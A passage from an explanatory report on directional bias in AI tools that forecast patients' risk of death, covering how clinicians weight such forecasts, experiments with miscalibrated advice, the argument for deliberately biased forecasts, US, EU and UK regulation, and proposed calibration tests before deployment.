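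A hospital can also keep a group of clinicians who do not see the forecasts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which clinicians have access to the model and compare outcomes between the two groups' patients. If clinicians without the model gave all 100 patients full treatment, 60 would die in their group and 92 in the other, and the harm would be obvious. A realistic effect would be harder to detect. If clinicians without the model withdrew treatment from 40% of such patients and clinicians with it from 44%, death rates would be 76% and 77.6%. A trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to detect that difference reliably, and more to account for differences between clinicians.

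Clinicians who don't see the forecast may be just as pessimistic. If they withdraw treatment from 80 of 100 patients on their own judgement, 92 die in each group. The trial would correctly show that the tool does no harm compared with current practice, but not that 32 of those patients could have lived. To learn that, doctors need outcomes from patients who received full treatment despite a poor forecast, like those in the Korean and Italian hospitals.

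## What happens when the tool's bias meets the clinician's own?

No study has given a tool with a known directional bias to clinicians with known biases of their own and then followed both their estimates and their decisions, but the links that researchers have measured allow a prediction. The calculation below uses invented patients. Its two main settings, a weight on advice of 0.5 and a decision threshold of 40%, are plausible but not measured.

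### Two patients and three tools

Suppose doctors offer a serious-illness conversation when they put the risk of death within six months above 40%. Patient A has a true risk of 50%, but his doctor is too hopeful and says 35%. Patient B has a true risk of 30%, but her doctor is too gloomy and says 45%. Without a tool, A misses a conversation he should have and B has one she doesn't yet need.

| Tool | Forecast for A | Doctor's final estimate for A | Forecast for B | Doctor's final estimate for B | Decisions |
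|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35% | – | 45% | both wrong |
| Calibrated | 50% | 42.5% | 30% | 37.5% | both right |
| Optimistic (10 points too low) | 40% | 37.5% | 20% | 32.5% | wrong for A |
| Pessimistic (10 points too high) | 60% | 47.5% | 40% | 42.5% | wrong for B |

With *w* for the weight on advice, the error in the final estimate is

final error = (1 − *w*) × doctor's error + *w* × tool's error

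For A and the optimistic tool, that is half of −15 plus half of −10, or −12.5 points. The tool's error adds to the hopeful doctor's error and offsets most of the gloomy doctor's.

Other weights and thresholds change the result:

| Weight | Threshold | Calibrated tool | Optimistic tool | Pessimistic tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | both wrong | both wrong | both wrong |
| 0.25 | 40% | both wrong | wrong for A | wrong for B |
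| 0.8 | 40% | both right | wrong for A | wrong for B |
| 0.5 | 10% | both right | both right | both right |
| 0.5 | 35% | wrong for B | both right | wrong for B |
| 0.5 | 45% | wrong for A | wrong for A | both right |

No tool changes either decision at a weight below 0.2, and the radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities moved only about 18% of the way toward them. At a weight of 0.25, each biased tool does better than the calibrated one, which moves both doctors in the right direction but not far enough. A calibrated tool may not always lead to the best decisions, because doctors keep part of their own error and a biased tool sometimes happens to cancel it.

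The direction of the effect is much more robust. Compared with a calibrated tool, an optimistic one can remove conversations but never add any, and a pessimistic one can only add them. This holds at every threshold and every positive weight, as long as the weight doesn't change with the forecast. A trial would refute this if clinicians randomly given the lower of two forecasts recommended more conversations, which could happen if the forecast looked so absurd that they reacted against it.

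A less certain prediction is that a tool cannot correct a decision when its forecast and the doctor's estimate are both on the wrong side of the threshold. This holds if doctors average the two numbers, because an average always lies between them, but people don't always average. The model that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to their radiologists adds up evidence instead. If 20% of all patients die, that model puts A at 43 to 48% and B at 46 to 52%, depending on the tool. Every tool then leads to the right decision for A and the wrong one for B. The lower forecast still produces the lower estimate.

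### Doctors who started out wrong

Alcorn, LaVigne and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Clinical Utility of the Bone Metastases Ensemble Trees*, tested a survival tool with ten radiation oncologists at Johns Hopkins. The oncologists estimated survival for 55 past patients whose cancer had spread to the bones, first unaided and then with the tool three to four weeks later. The patients had lived 5.9 months on average. The oncologists' average estimate fell from 7.9 months to 6.9, which removed about half of their overestimate. If the tool's forecasts were right on average, this implies that the oncologists gave them a weight of about 0.5.

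The decisions are harder to interpret. The oncologists chose a single dose of radiotherapy, which suits patients with little time left, slightly more often (up from 4.9% of cases to 6.8%). But they recommended hospice less often, down from 55.8% to 53.1%, and surgery more often, up from 28.7% to 38.6%. Shorter forecasts should have led to more hospice recommendations and fewer for surgery. The tool also displayed treatment recommendations, which may explain the increase in surgery, and the study had no comparison group.

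The oncologists' median confidence in their estimates also rose from 6 to 8 out of 10, and so did their willingness to share them with patients. If the tool had overestimated survival by two months, as the oncologists did, it would not have corrected their estimates, but it might still have made them more confident in the wrong figure and more willing to share it.

Prostate specialists had a different bias. In *Understanding of prognosis in non-metastatic prostate cancer*, Thurtle, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) showed 190 clinicians 12 written cases, half of them with forecasts from a calculator called PREDICT Prostate. Without the forecasts, the clinicians' average estimate of the risk of death from the cancer within 15 years was 1.9 times the calculator's, and their average estimate of the survival benefit from surgery or radiotherapy was 5.4 times the calculator's. Clinicians who saw the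 forecasts were less likely to recommend these treatments in 11 of the 12 cases. For one 75-year-old man, the average likelihood of recommending them was 32.5% without the forecast and 19.1% with it.

The study measured clinicians' errors against the calculator's forecasts rather than actual deaths. If the calculator were too optimistic, part of the clinicians' apparent error would be the calculator's, and some of the treatment they gave up would have been worthwhile. They would probably not have noticed, since the vast majority said the forecasts were similar to what they expected.

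### What each error costs the patient

In the calculation, A's doctor continues as if there were time. A is then likely to get treatment A would not have chosen, and to get palliative care late or never. Both are common among US Medicare patients with advanced cancer. *Contemporary Patterns of End-of-Life Care Among Medicare Beneficiaries With Advanced Cancer* found high rates of acute care and cancer drugs near death, little palliative care and late enrolment in hospice. The paper suggests uncertain prognosis as one reason, but did not measure doctors' forecasts.

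Earlier palliative care seems to prevent some of this. *The ALLAN trial* cites a randomised study of metastatic lung cancer in which early palliative care halved the risk of intravenous chemotherapy in the last two months of life. It also cites a retrospective study in which patients who entered palliative care more than 30 days before death had their last chemotherapy a median of 73 days before they died, compared with 44 days for other patients. Overall survival did not differ, so if the comparison is fair, the late chemotherapy did not extend life.

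Care also conflicts with patients' recorded wishes for reasons unrelated to forecasts. *Measuring Goal-Concordant Care Using Electronic Clinical Notes* divided patients' care into 398 periods between discussions of goals and found a clear conflict in 19% of them. In another 32%, the notes were too unclear to judge. Nobody knows how much of the conflict a better forecast would prevent.

B's doctor makes the opposite mistake. If this only leads to an early conversation, B may be upset but loses little else. The greater danger is that a gloomy estimate also leads the doctor to withhold treatment. *Burying our mistakes* cites several studies in which doctors' decisions to limit treatment correlated strongly with a prediction that the patient was unlikely to survive. After a severe brain injury, patients with such a prediction may go without a ventilator, pressure monitoring in the skull or neurosurgery.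 *Neurological Outcome Beyond the ICU in Patients with Severe Acute Brain Injury* describes a study that matched patients who died after treatment was withdrawn with similar patients whose treatment continued. The results suggested that a substantial proportion of those who died might have survived and been partly independent a year later.

A tool can encourage this even when its probabilities are roughly right. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts hospital deaths among neurological intensive care patients. Its calibration was acceptable, apart from mild overprediction at the highest risks, but nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk survived to leave hospital. The paper warns against using the high-risk cut-off as a trigger for limiting treatment.

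Pessimism can also lead to more care. The prostate specialists were too pessimistic about untreated cancer, which led them towards surgery and radiotherapy that some men did not need.

### The case for a deliberate bias

If doctors of dying patients are usually too hopeful, a hospital could install a tool that is too gloomy by just enough to offset them. Setting the final error to zero gives the bias it would need:

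tool's bias = −doctor's error × (1 − *w*)/*w*

For A, whose doctor is 15 points too low, the forecast has to be 15 points too high, or 65%, if the doctor gives it a weight of 0.5, and 45 points too high, or 95%, if the weight is 0.25. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, derive the same correction for any adviser who knows a person's first estimate and how much weight that person gives advice. The argument for this correction is serious, because a forecast is meant to lead to a good decision, and an accurate one doesn't help A if it leaves the doctor at 38%.

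*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports the best-known experiment in favour of miscalibrated advice. Members of the public answered two-choice questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcasm and people's incomes, saw advice with a stated confidence, and could then revise their answers. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants. In the first round, people changed their answers only about half the time. The researchers modelled that behaviour and used the model to choose how far to move the advice's confidence away from 50%, without changing the recommended answer. Moving the log odds 1 further from zero, for example, turns 60% into 80% and 40% into 20%.

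New participants then saw either the original or the exaggerated advice. Exaggeration improved final accuracy in nearly all the tasks, and by 5.2 percentage points in a repeat with British participants. It helped most where the advice was most accurate, as one would expect, because it also makes wrong advice more persuasive. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe exaggeration as a nudge that helps people absorb what a probability means. They acknowledge that it can mislead, that it is not ready for practical use, and that they tested no clinicians.

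An experiment from November 2026 provides contrary evidence. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) asked 300 novices to judge the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. They practised first with correct answers, then with predictions from an AI that was right about 94% of the time, and then took a test without the AI. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another group saw well-calibrated probabilities, mostly near 0 or 100%, and a third saw only "cancerous" or "not cancerous".

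Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its average squared calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, which is roughly equivalent to a typical gap shrinking from 25 percentage points to 20. These participants learned to be less certain in general, but they did not learn which cells were hard to judge, and their accuracy improved no more than the other groups' did. They were tested in the same session, so the effect may not last.

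The two experiments had different aims. Exaggerated confidence helped people while they could see the advice, and understated confidence helped people who later had to judge without it, so a hospital could not get both benefits from one display.

### Under-confidence is not pessimism

Neither experiment tested a directional bias. If an under-confident tool halves the log odds, a 10% risk becomes 25% and a 90% risk becomes 75%, so the average forecast stays at 50% in a group with equal numbers of each. The blood-cell experiment also used equal numbers of cancerous and healthy cells. The cautious display mainly changed the slope that relates people's probabilities to the truth. Participants initially tended to underestimate cancer slightly, but this tendency had largely disappeared in all three groups by the test.

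In most hospitals the risks are not balanced. If every patient has a 10% risk of death and the tool shows 25%, its under-confidence creates a strong pessimistic bias. Exaggeration turns the 10% into about 4%, which is an optimistic bias. A hospital that copied either display for a mortality tool could therefore introduce a directional bias unintentionally.

### Clinicians who differ, and who catch on

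A correction that makes the average estimate accurate can still leave every doctor's estimate wrong. Suppose all the doctors in a hospital put the risk of death ten points too low. Half of them adopt the tool's figure and half ignore it, so the average weight on the tool is 0.5 and the formula makes its forecasts ten points too high. The average final estimate is right, but half the estimates are ten points too high and the other half are ten points too low. With a calibrated tool, the half who adopt its figure would have had correct estimates.

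In *Use of a Decision Support Tool on Prognosis of Work Ability*, insurance doctors whose prognosis differed from the tool's changed it in only 22% of cases, though this measure could have missed small shifts. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) argues for adjusting advice, but makes an exception that roughly fits these doctors. If someone either always or never follows the advice, the best advice is the best decision, however likely that person is to follow it.

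Defenders reply that the adjustment should be tailored to each doctor. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) uses simulated experts to test AI advisers that account for each expert's errors and readiness to follow advice. This answers the objection in principle, but a hospital would have to know each doctor's bias for each kind of patient. That bias varies with how long patients have left to live, and few doctors see enough patients of each kind for a hospital to measure it.

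Second opinions cause a similar problem. Suppose half the doctors also ask a chatbot whose forecast is 20 points too high, and those who ask give it half the total weight. By Liu and Sinchaisri's formula, the best single forecast a hospital could show would still leave the estimates of doctors who didn't ask four points too low and the estimates of those who did eight points too high. The researchers also tested a simple version of the adjustment on 69 people who made forecasts in the role of a city manager. It reduced the average error but did not remove it, partly because it assumed that people would ignore their own first estimates, when they actually gave those estimates about a third of the weight.

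Doctors may also adapt to the bias. If they learn that the tool's estimates run ten points high, they can subtract ten points and cancel the intended correction. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that they did not study this. A doctor working alone might rarely discover the bias, but any published validation would reveal it, so the scheme depends on nobody publishing one.

Weather forecasting is a partial precedent. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 US locations and found them biased towards rain. Nate Silver, quoted by Econlib, says such bias in commercial forecasts is probably deliberate. A deliberate bias can evidently persist in public use, though viewers can adjust for it because they find out the next day whether it rained.

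### When the patient sees the number

A forecast adjusted for an oncologist's optimism is wrong for anyone else. If A reads 65% in his online record, the formula hasn't accounted for his own beliefs, and his true risk is still 50%. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of predicting the chance of a live birth after IVF. Overestimating that chance gives couples false hope as they go through treatment, and underestimating the chance of conceiving without treatment may lead a woman to risk side effects unnecessarily.

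A hospital could show the adjusted figure to doctors and the calibrated one to patients. The hospital's systems would then hold two different risks of death for the same patient, and the oncologist could hardly explain the difference without revealing the adjustment. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* is stricter, saying that its findings do "not license covertly misreporting model uncertainty" and that the calibrated probability should remain available next to any altered display. Disclosure does little harm to a training exercise, because trainees can practise with probabilities they know are cautious. But it would probably ruin a correction that works only while the doctor takes the number at face value.

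### Values inside a probability

A hospital might also want high forecasts for a reason unrelated to doctors' errors, namely that it considers a missed conversation worse than a needless one. Developers often build in such a preference by giving one kind of error more weight during training. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the formula for what happens to the output. If *q* is the true risk and a missed death counts *k* times as much as a false alarm, the tool reports

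*kq* / (*kq* + 1 − *q*)

With *k* at 1.5, which corresponds to a 40% threshold, B's 30% risk comes out as 39%. With *k* at 9, for a 10% threshold, it comes out as 79%. B is equally ill in both hospitals, but a reader who sees the 79% cannot tell how much of it reflects B's illness and how much reflects the hospital's policy.

Weighting one kind of error more heavily during training can also make the tool worse. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, trained models to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, treating a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. In every run, models trained without this weighting, with their predictions adjusted for it afterwards, did better even when judged by the 99-to-1 standard. Under the weighting, a 20% chance of pneumonia is reported as 96% and a 60% chance as 99%, so training does little to teach the model the difference between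 them.

Gans generalises the result. Under certain conditions, a model trained without preferences is at least as good as one trained with them for every later decision, however serious each kind of error turns out to be. Gans points out that some common ways of weighting errors may not meet those conditions.

Separating probabilities from values is an old principle in medicine. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the decision analysts of the 1950s and gives the example of a short 14-year-old boy with no clear hormone deficiency. He may think a possible two centimetres of extra height is worth years of daily growth hormone injections, while his doctor or insurer may not, even if they all accept the same estimate of how much he would grow.

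Gans also gives the best argument on the other side. Probabilities take effort to use, and a busy doctor may ignore a precise one. A cruder output with the preferences already built in can then lead to better decisions, even though it contains less information. Users in his model cannot redesign what the tool shows them, but a hospital can, and it can simplify the output without altering the probability. It could display B's risk as 30% and add that the hospital recommends a conversation above 40%. The doctor can apply that recommendation without effort, and if B would want the conversation at 20%, she or her doctor can see that the hospital's rule doesn't suit her.

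## What do guidelines and regulators now require?

When a hospital shows its doctors a predicted 30% risk of death without qualification, it relies on someone having checked that about 30% of such patients die. Suppose a six-month mortality tool has an AUROC of 0.85 but predicts an average risk of 30% for a group of patients, 40% of whom die. As of December 2026, researchers could publish a study of this tool that follows every major guideline, and its developer could probably sell it lawfully in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Some of the rules make the error more likely to be found, but no general rule limits its size.

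### Checklists for researchers

Medical journals commonly ask researchers to follow a reporting guideline, a checklist of what a paper should contain. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that build or test a prediction model, and TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers studies of large language models. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for small, early studies of an AI tool in real care, and CONSORT-AI (2020) is for randomised trials. PROBAST+AI (2025) is instead a set of questions that reviewers use to appraise a published prediction study.

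| Guideline | Calibration | Subgroups | Human use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | State the performance measures, for example calibration | Report performance in key subgroups | State the expertise that users need |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Choose and justify measures that suit the task | Describe the patients behind the data | Describe human assessors and oversight |
| PROBAST+AI | Judge whether the study assessed calibration properly | Judge whether the data fit the intended patients | Not a main concern |
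| DECIDE-AI | No specific item | Describe any methods for fairness | Report how often users agreed with the tool or changed their minds |
| CONSORT-AI | No specific item | Follow the general rules for trials | Explain how the output contributed to decisions |

Reporting guidelines don't set a minimum level of accuracy. A paper that reports an observed/expected ratio of 1.33 with a confidence interval and a calibration curve has followed TRIPOD+AI, and the researchers may still call the tool satisfactory. Hashiguchi and colleagues called PREDICT satisfactory in Japan despite its large errors, and readers could disagree only because the paper included the figures.

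PROBAST+AI comes closest to giving a verdict on a tool, but reviewers use it to rate a study's "risk of bias", meaning the chance that flaws in the study have distorted its results. A rigorous validation study showing that a tool is ten points too optimistic would be rated at low risk of bias. A hospital manager who saw that rating in a review could easily mistake it for approval of the tool.

The guidelines for studies in real care cover the tool's users in more detail. Under DECIDE-AI, researchers describe when and why users departed from the AI's advice and whether the advice changed their minds. If they also recorded each user's estimate before seeing the advice, readers could calculate the weight on advice. CONSORT-AI includes an item on performance errors, but researchers can satisfy it by explaining why they did not analyse them. A trial like REVEAL-HF could therefore meet every item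 without reporting the average forecast alongside the death rate.

### Which mortality scores are medical devices?

How US law treats a tool depends first on whether it is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software for clinicians from that category. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency interprets this exemption. The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January and corrected it on 29 January.

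Software has to meet four conditions to be exempt:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an electrocardiogram trace.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses, single laboratory results and published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of its advice independently, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

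The FDA intends to enforce its device rules for some mortality scores but not others. One example in its guidance is software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, using the patient's clinical characteristics and published evidence. The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if a professional reviews the estimate and uses it for planning. Software that predicts death during an operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide an immediate escalation of care, remains a regulated device. For heart disease, the guidance similarly distinguishes a forecast of future cardiovascular events from a forecast for the next 24 hours.

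Some of the tools in earlier sections would probably fall into the following categories if a company sold them. This classification is an interpretation of the FDA's guidance, since the agency has not ruled on these tools.

| Tool | Deciding feature | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month mortality from cancer patients' records | No urgent decision | Little or no FDA oversight, if clinicians can review the basis |
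| One-year mortality in heart failure | No urgent decision | The same |
| Risk forecasts during surgery | Urgent decisions | Device |
| Risk of death from an electrocardiogram | Analyses a signal | Device |
| LLM forecast from a brain scan | Analyses an image | Device |
| Survival forecast shown directly to patients | User is not a professional | Device |

Lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 version changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, while Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant one. Sheppard Mullin's reading seems more accurate for prognosis. The 2022 version treated a risk score for a specific disease or condition as too specific an output to be exempt. The FDA now says it will not enforce the rules against software that gives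 a single output, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

That test is poorly suited to forecasts. The National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. One can at least imagine how to judge this for a choice of antibiotic, but it is much less clear what it would mean for "30%" to be the only clinically appropriate option. The lung transplant example suggests that the FDA will accept longer-term mortality estimates anyway, but developers have to infer this.

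### Reviewing the basis of a number

The fourth condition matters most for a mortality tool. To meet it, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in validation studies. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data represent their patients and whether performance is untested or highly variable in some groups. The output for each patient should also flag missing or unexpected data.

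The guidance gives an example of a tool that fails this condition. The tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It counts as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose its inputs, the make-up of its training and validation data, or the variables that mattered most for each recommendation. A bare list of high-risk patients, like the one clinicians received in the Pennsylvania trial, might fail for the same reason if a company sold it.

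But the condition concerns what developers disclose, and the recommended disclosures do not include calibration. The developer of the tool with the ten-point error could list every input, describe the training hospitals and report the AUROC of 0.85. An oncologist could review all of this for the 71-year-old man with lung cancer, agree that each factor matters, and still be unable to tell that his 30% estimate should be 40%. Clinicians did not reliably notice a model's bias even when explanations revealed it.

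The FDA defines automation bias in the guidance and denies the exemption to software for urgent decisions because clinicians would have too little time to consider other information. Time to consider other information is a sensible safeguard against a wrong drug dose, but not against a directional bias.

A tool that counts as a medical device faces more scrutiny. Developers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. An FDA reviewer can ask about calibration, and a careful one would do so for any tool that reports a probability. The FDA might still clear a tool whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points if the developer sold it for ranking patients, or if the earlier device had the same fault.

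Developers also have less official advice on evidence than they had a year ago. Sheppard Mullin reports that on 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on clinically evaluating medical software, but the agency's decision support guidance of 29 January still lists it among existing policies.

### The end of the model card

Separate US rules have governed what health-record software must disclose. Since January 2025, developers of certified record software that includes a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about the tool, in what is often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them: who built and funded the tool, the intended patients, the training data, the known risks, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks.

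Both duties are about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, removed them in its final rule HTI-5, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The rule's main provisions take effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

ONC gave its reasons in the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025). Software developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the cards. It had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one, or that the cards had led any hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It had once estimated that better choices of sepsis model alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but now believed such benefits were not appearing.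 Developers also complained that the rules applied to them but not to the many other technology companies selling similar AI.

The last complaint is fair. The evidence about use is weaker than it sounds, because the cards had existed for less than a year when ONC published the proposal, and a purchasing committee may read a card without leaving any public trace. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some made this point about who actually reads the cards. ONC backed down on many of the other proposed removals. The proposal marked 34 of the programme's 60 criteria for removal, according to a letter from the California Attorney General (2026). The final rule removed only 14 and left 39 unchanged, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, but it still removed the model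 cards.

For a directional bias, the loss is smaller than the dispute suggests. Developers had to report how valid a tool's predictions were, but they could choose the measure, and AUROC was enough. The tool with the ten-point error could therefore have had a complete and truthful card without revealing the error. Hospitals do lose information that could help them start looking for the error themselves, such as a description of the training patients to compare with their own. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their contracts, though a small hospital may not have the bargaining power to do so.

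The main federal rule that still applies to many of these tools is the ban on discrimination in health care. Hospitals that receive federal funds must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. The rule could apply to a tool that is far too optimistic about the oldest patients, as PREDICT is in the Netherlands. It doesn't cover a tool that is ten points too optimistic about everyone, because such a tool treats all groups alike.

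### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law is clearer about forecasts. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 lists prediction and prognosis among the purposes that make software a medical device, and it does not exempt tools whose basis a doctor can review. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an independent organisation, called a notified body, has to assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do. A tool that prompts conversations might be class IIa, while one that informs the withdrawal of life support could be class III, the highest.

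The manufacturer has to show that the device performs as intended, support this with clinical evidence and keep collecting data after sale. A notified body therefore has several chances to notice a ten-point error, but the Regulation contains no figure for acceptable calibration, and the evidence needed depends largely on what the manufacturer claims. An AUROC may be enough if the claim is only that the device identifies the patients at highest risk, but if the device is claimed to give each patient's probability of death, an assessor ought to ask whether the probabilities are right.

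Some older tools have not had this assessment. Software that manufacturers self-certified under the previous rules can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if, among other conditions, its design does not change significantly. A manufacturer that discovers a bias might therefore hesitate to recalibrate the tool, in case this counts as a significant change.

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Providers must examine their data for biases, design the system for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and state in the instructions how accurate it is and how they measured this. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance in particular groups. The people who oversee the system must be able to stay aware of automation bias. For systems that keep learning after sale, providers must reduce the risk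 that biased outputs feed into later inputs. A similar problem arises when a prognostic tool is retrained on deaths that its own forecasts helped to cause.

None of these duties applies to prognostic devices yet. As passed, the Act would apply them to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest, and in December 2025 it proposed no longer applying the high-risk duties directly to medical devices. Even if the duties took full effect, a provider could choose AUROC as its accuracy measure, so the ten-point error could pass under the Act too.

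A biased prognostic tool would probably pass most easily in Great Britain. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still applies 2002 regulations based on older EU law. Their definition of a device does not mention prognosis, although the MHRA usually counts decision support software as a device if it applies a calculation or algorithm to a patient's data. Much of this software falls into class I, where manufacturers declare their own compliance and no outside body checks the evidence before sale. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use, which could reveal a bias if anyone compares forecasts with deaths. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

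### Chatbots that nobody sells for medicine

If the man with lung cancer asks a general chatbot how long he has to live, he will probably get an answer that no medical regulator has assessed. Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its maker intends and advertises. EU law doesn't count general-purpose software as a medical device even when people use it in health care, and the MHRA said in 2023 that general LLMs were unlikely to be devices unless their developers directed them towards medical purposes. A company that sells a chatbot as a general assistant, and tells users not to rely on it for medical advice, can usually avoid medical device regulation.

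In the United States, the FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, so a cancer survival app sold to patients would come under its oversight even if the app were well calibrated. Yet patients and doctors can ask a general chatbot the same question, even though nobody has checked its forecasts against actual deaths.

In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for views on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper sets no requirements. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

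The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the framework in the FDA's discussion paper as having two axes: how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A chatbot that only answers questions has little independence, but the consequences of a wrong survival forecast could be very serious, since a patient may accept or refuse treatment because of it. The Chamber supports the two axes but wants the FDA to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. If the agency agrees, most general chatbots would stay outside the framework, however serious their errors were.

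### Access, speed and local adaptation

The case for light rules is stronger for prognostic tools than it may look, because the alternative to an AI forecast is a doctor's unaided one. Doctors can be far too hopeful about patients with weeks to live. A tool that was wrong by ten points could be more accurate than some doctors, and a rule that kept it off the market for two years would leave those doctors' patients with the less accurate forecasts. The Chamber warns that a badly judged framework could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment, though its warning covers rules that err "in either direction".

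The best argument against strict central approval is that models need local adaptation. PREDICT was too optimistic in one country and too pessimistic in another, so no central approval could have certified its probabilities for both. Recalibrating the model on local patients would correct this, but any rule that makes software changes slow or expensive discourages it. The FDA lets developers obtain approval in advance for planned changes, which helps with regulated devices. For models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb has proposed a separate framework, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that they should be neither regulated like commercial devices nor left unregulated.

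Supporters of stricter rules can reply that hospitals may not adapt a tool even when they are free to. To find a bias, a hospital needs enough patients, complete death records and someone to analyse them. Large academic centres have these, but a small hospital that buys the same tool often does not, and it can more easily read a figure that the developer had to publish than produce its own.

Outside checks can also reveal errors that a vendor has little reason to disclose. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest brought the total to 84%. The AI leaned strongly towards not approving, and the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denied care. This is known because the government kept records, which became public through a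 lawsuit. An insurer or hospital paid to reduce costly care near death could have a similar interest in pessimistic forecasts, although these records don't cover prognosis.

Much of the dispute is about paperwork, delay and who pays, but a requirement aimed at directional bias need not add much paperwork, delay or cost. A developer that has validated a mortality tool already has the data on forecasts and deaths. Reporting "average forecast 30%, died 40%", overall and for the main patient groups, would take a few lines. Hospitals could still recalibrate the tool, and a regulator could compare the figures with a pass mark if one were ever agreed. ONC's objection that clinicians don't read model cards applies less to so short a summary, which a purchasing committee needs to read only once, before it signs.

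## What tests would reveal a directional bias before deployment?

A hospital can test whether a tool's forecasts are too hopeful or too gloomy, whatever the law requires of the developer. The six tests below are a proposed sequence, and most of the methods already exist. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* suggests a similar order for tools that choose heart-rhythm drugs: external validation, silent running, a study of clinicians, a randomised trial, and surveillance. Testing for directional bias also requires signed measures of error, a check on wording, and an experiment with deliberately wrong forecasts.

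| Test | Failure it could reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Signed calibration on local patients | A tool that is optimistic in one country and pessimistic in another, like PREDICT | Established method; a tolerance based on the decision is a proposal |
| Opposite wording, for LLMs | Answers that change with the way the question is put | Research method; proposal for hospitals |
| Simulated cases with biased versions | Clinicians or patients who follow a wrong forecast | Research method in diagnosis; proposal for prognosis |
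| Silent running | Faulty or unfamiliar live data | Established, but without formal guidelines |
| Randomised introduction | Forecasts that change no decisions, or the wrong ones | Established, but rare |
| Monitoring with limits | Death rates that change after launch | Established method; preset limits for withdrawal are a proposal |

### Nine hundred patients and 270 deaths

The hospital starts by running the tool on its own past patients and comparing predicted deaths with actual ones. If φ is the share of patients who die and n is the number of patients, the standard error of the logarithm of the observed/expected ratio is

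SE(ln O/E) = √((1 − φ)/(nφ))

With 900 patients and a 30% death rate, there are 270 deaths and the standard error is √(0.7/270), or 0.051. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the hospital knows the ratio to within about 10%. To get the same precision for a subgroup that makes up a fifth of its patients, it needs 900 patients from that subgroup, which means about 4,500 in total. Rarer outcomes require more patients, and at a 5% death rate the overall figure alone would require about 7,300.

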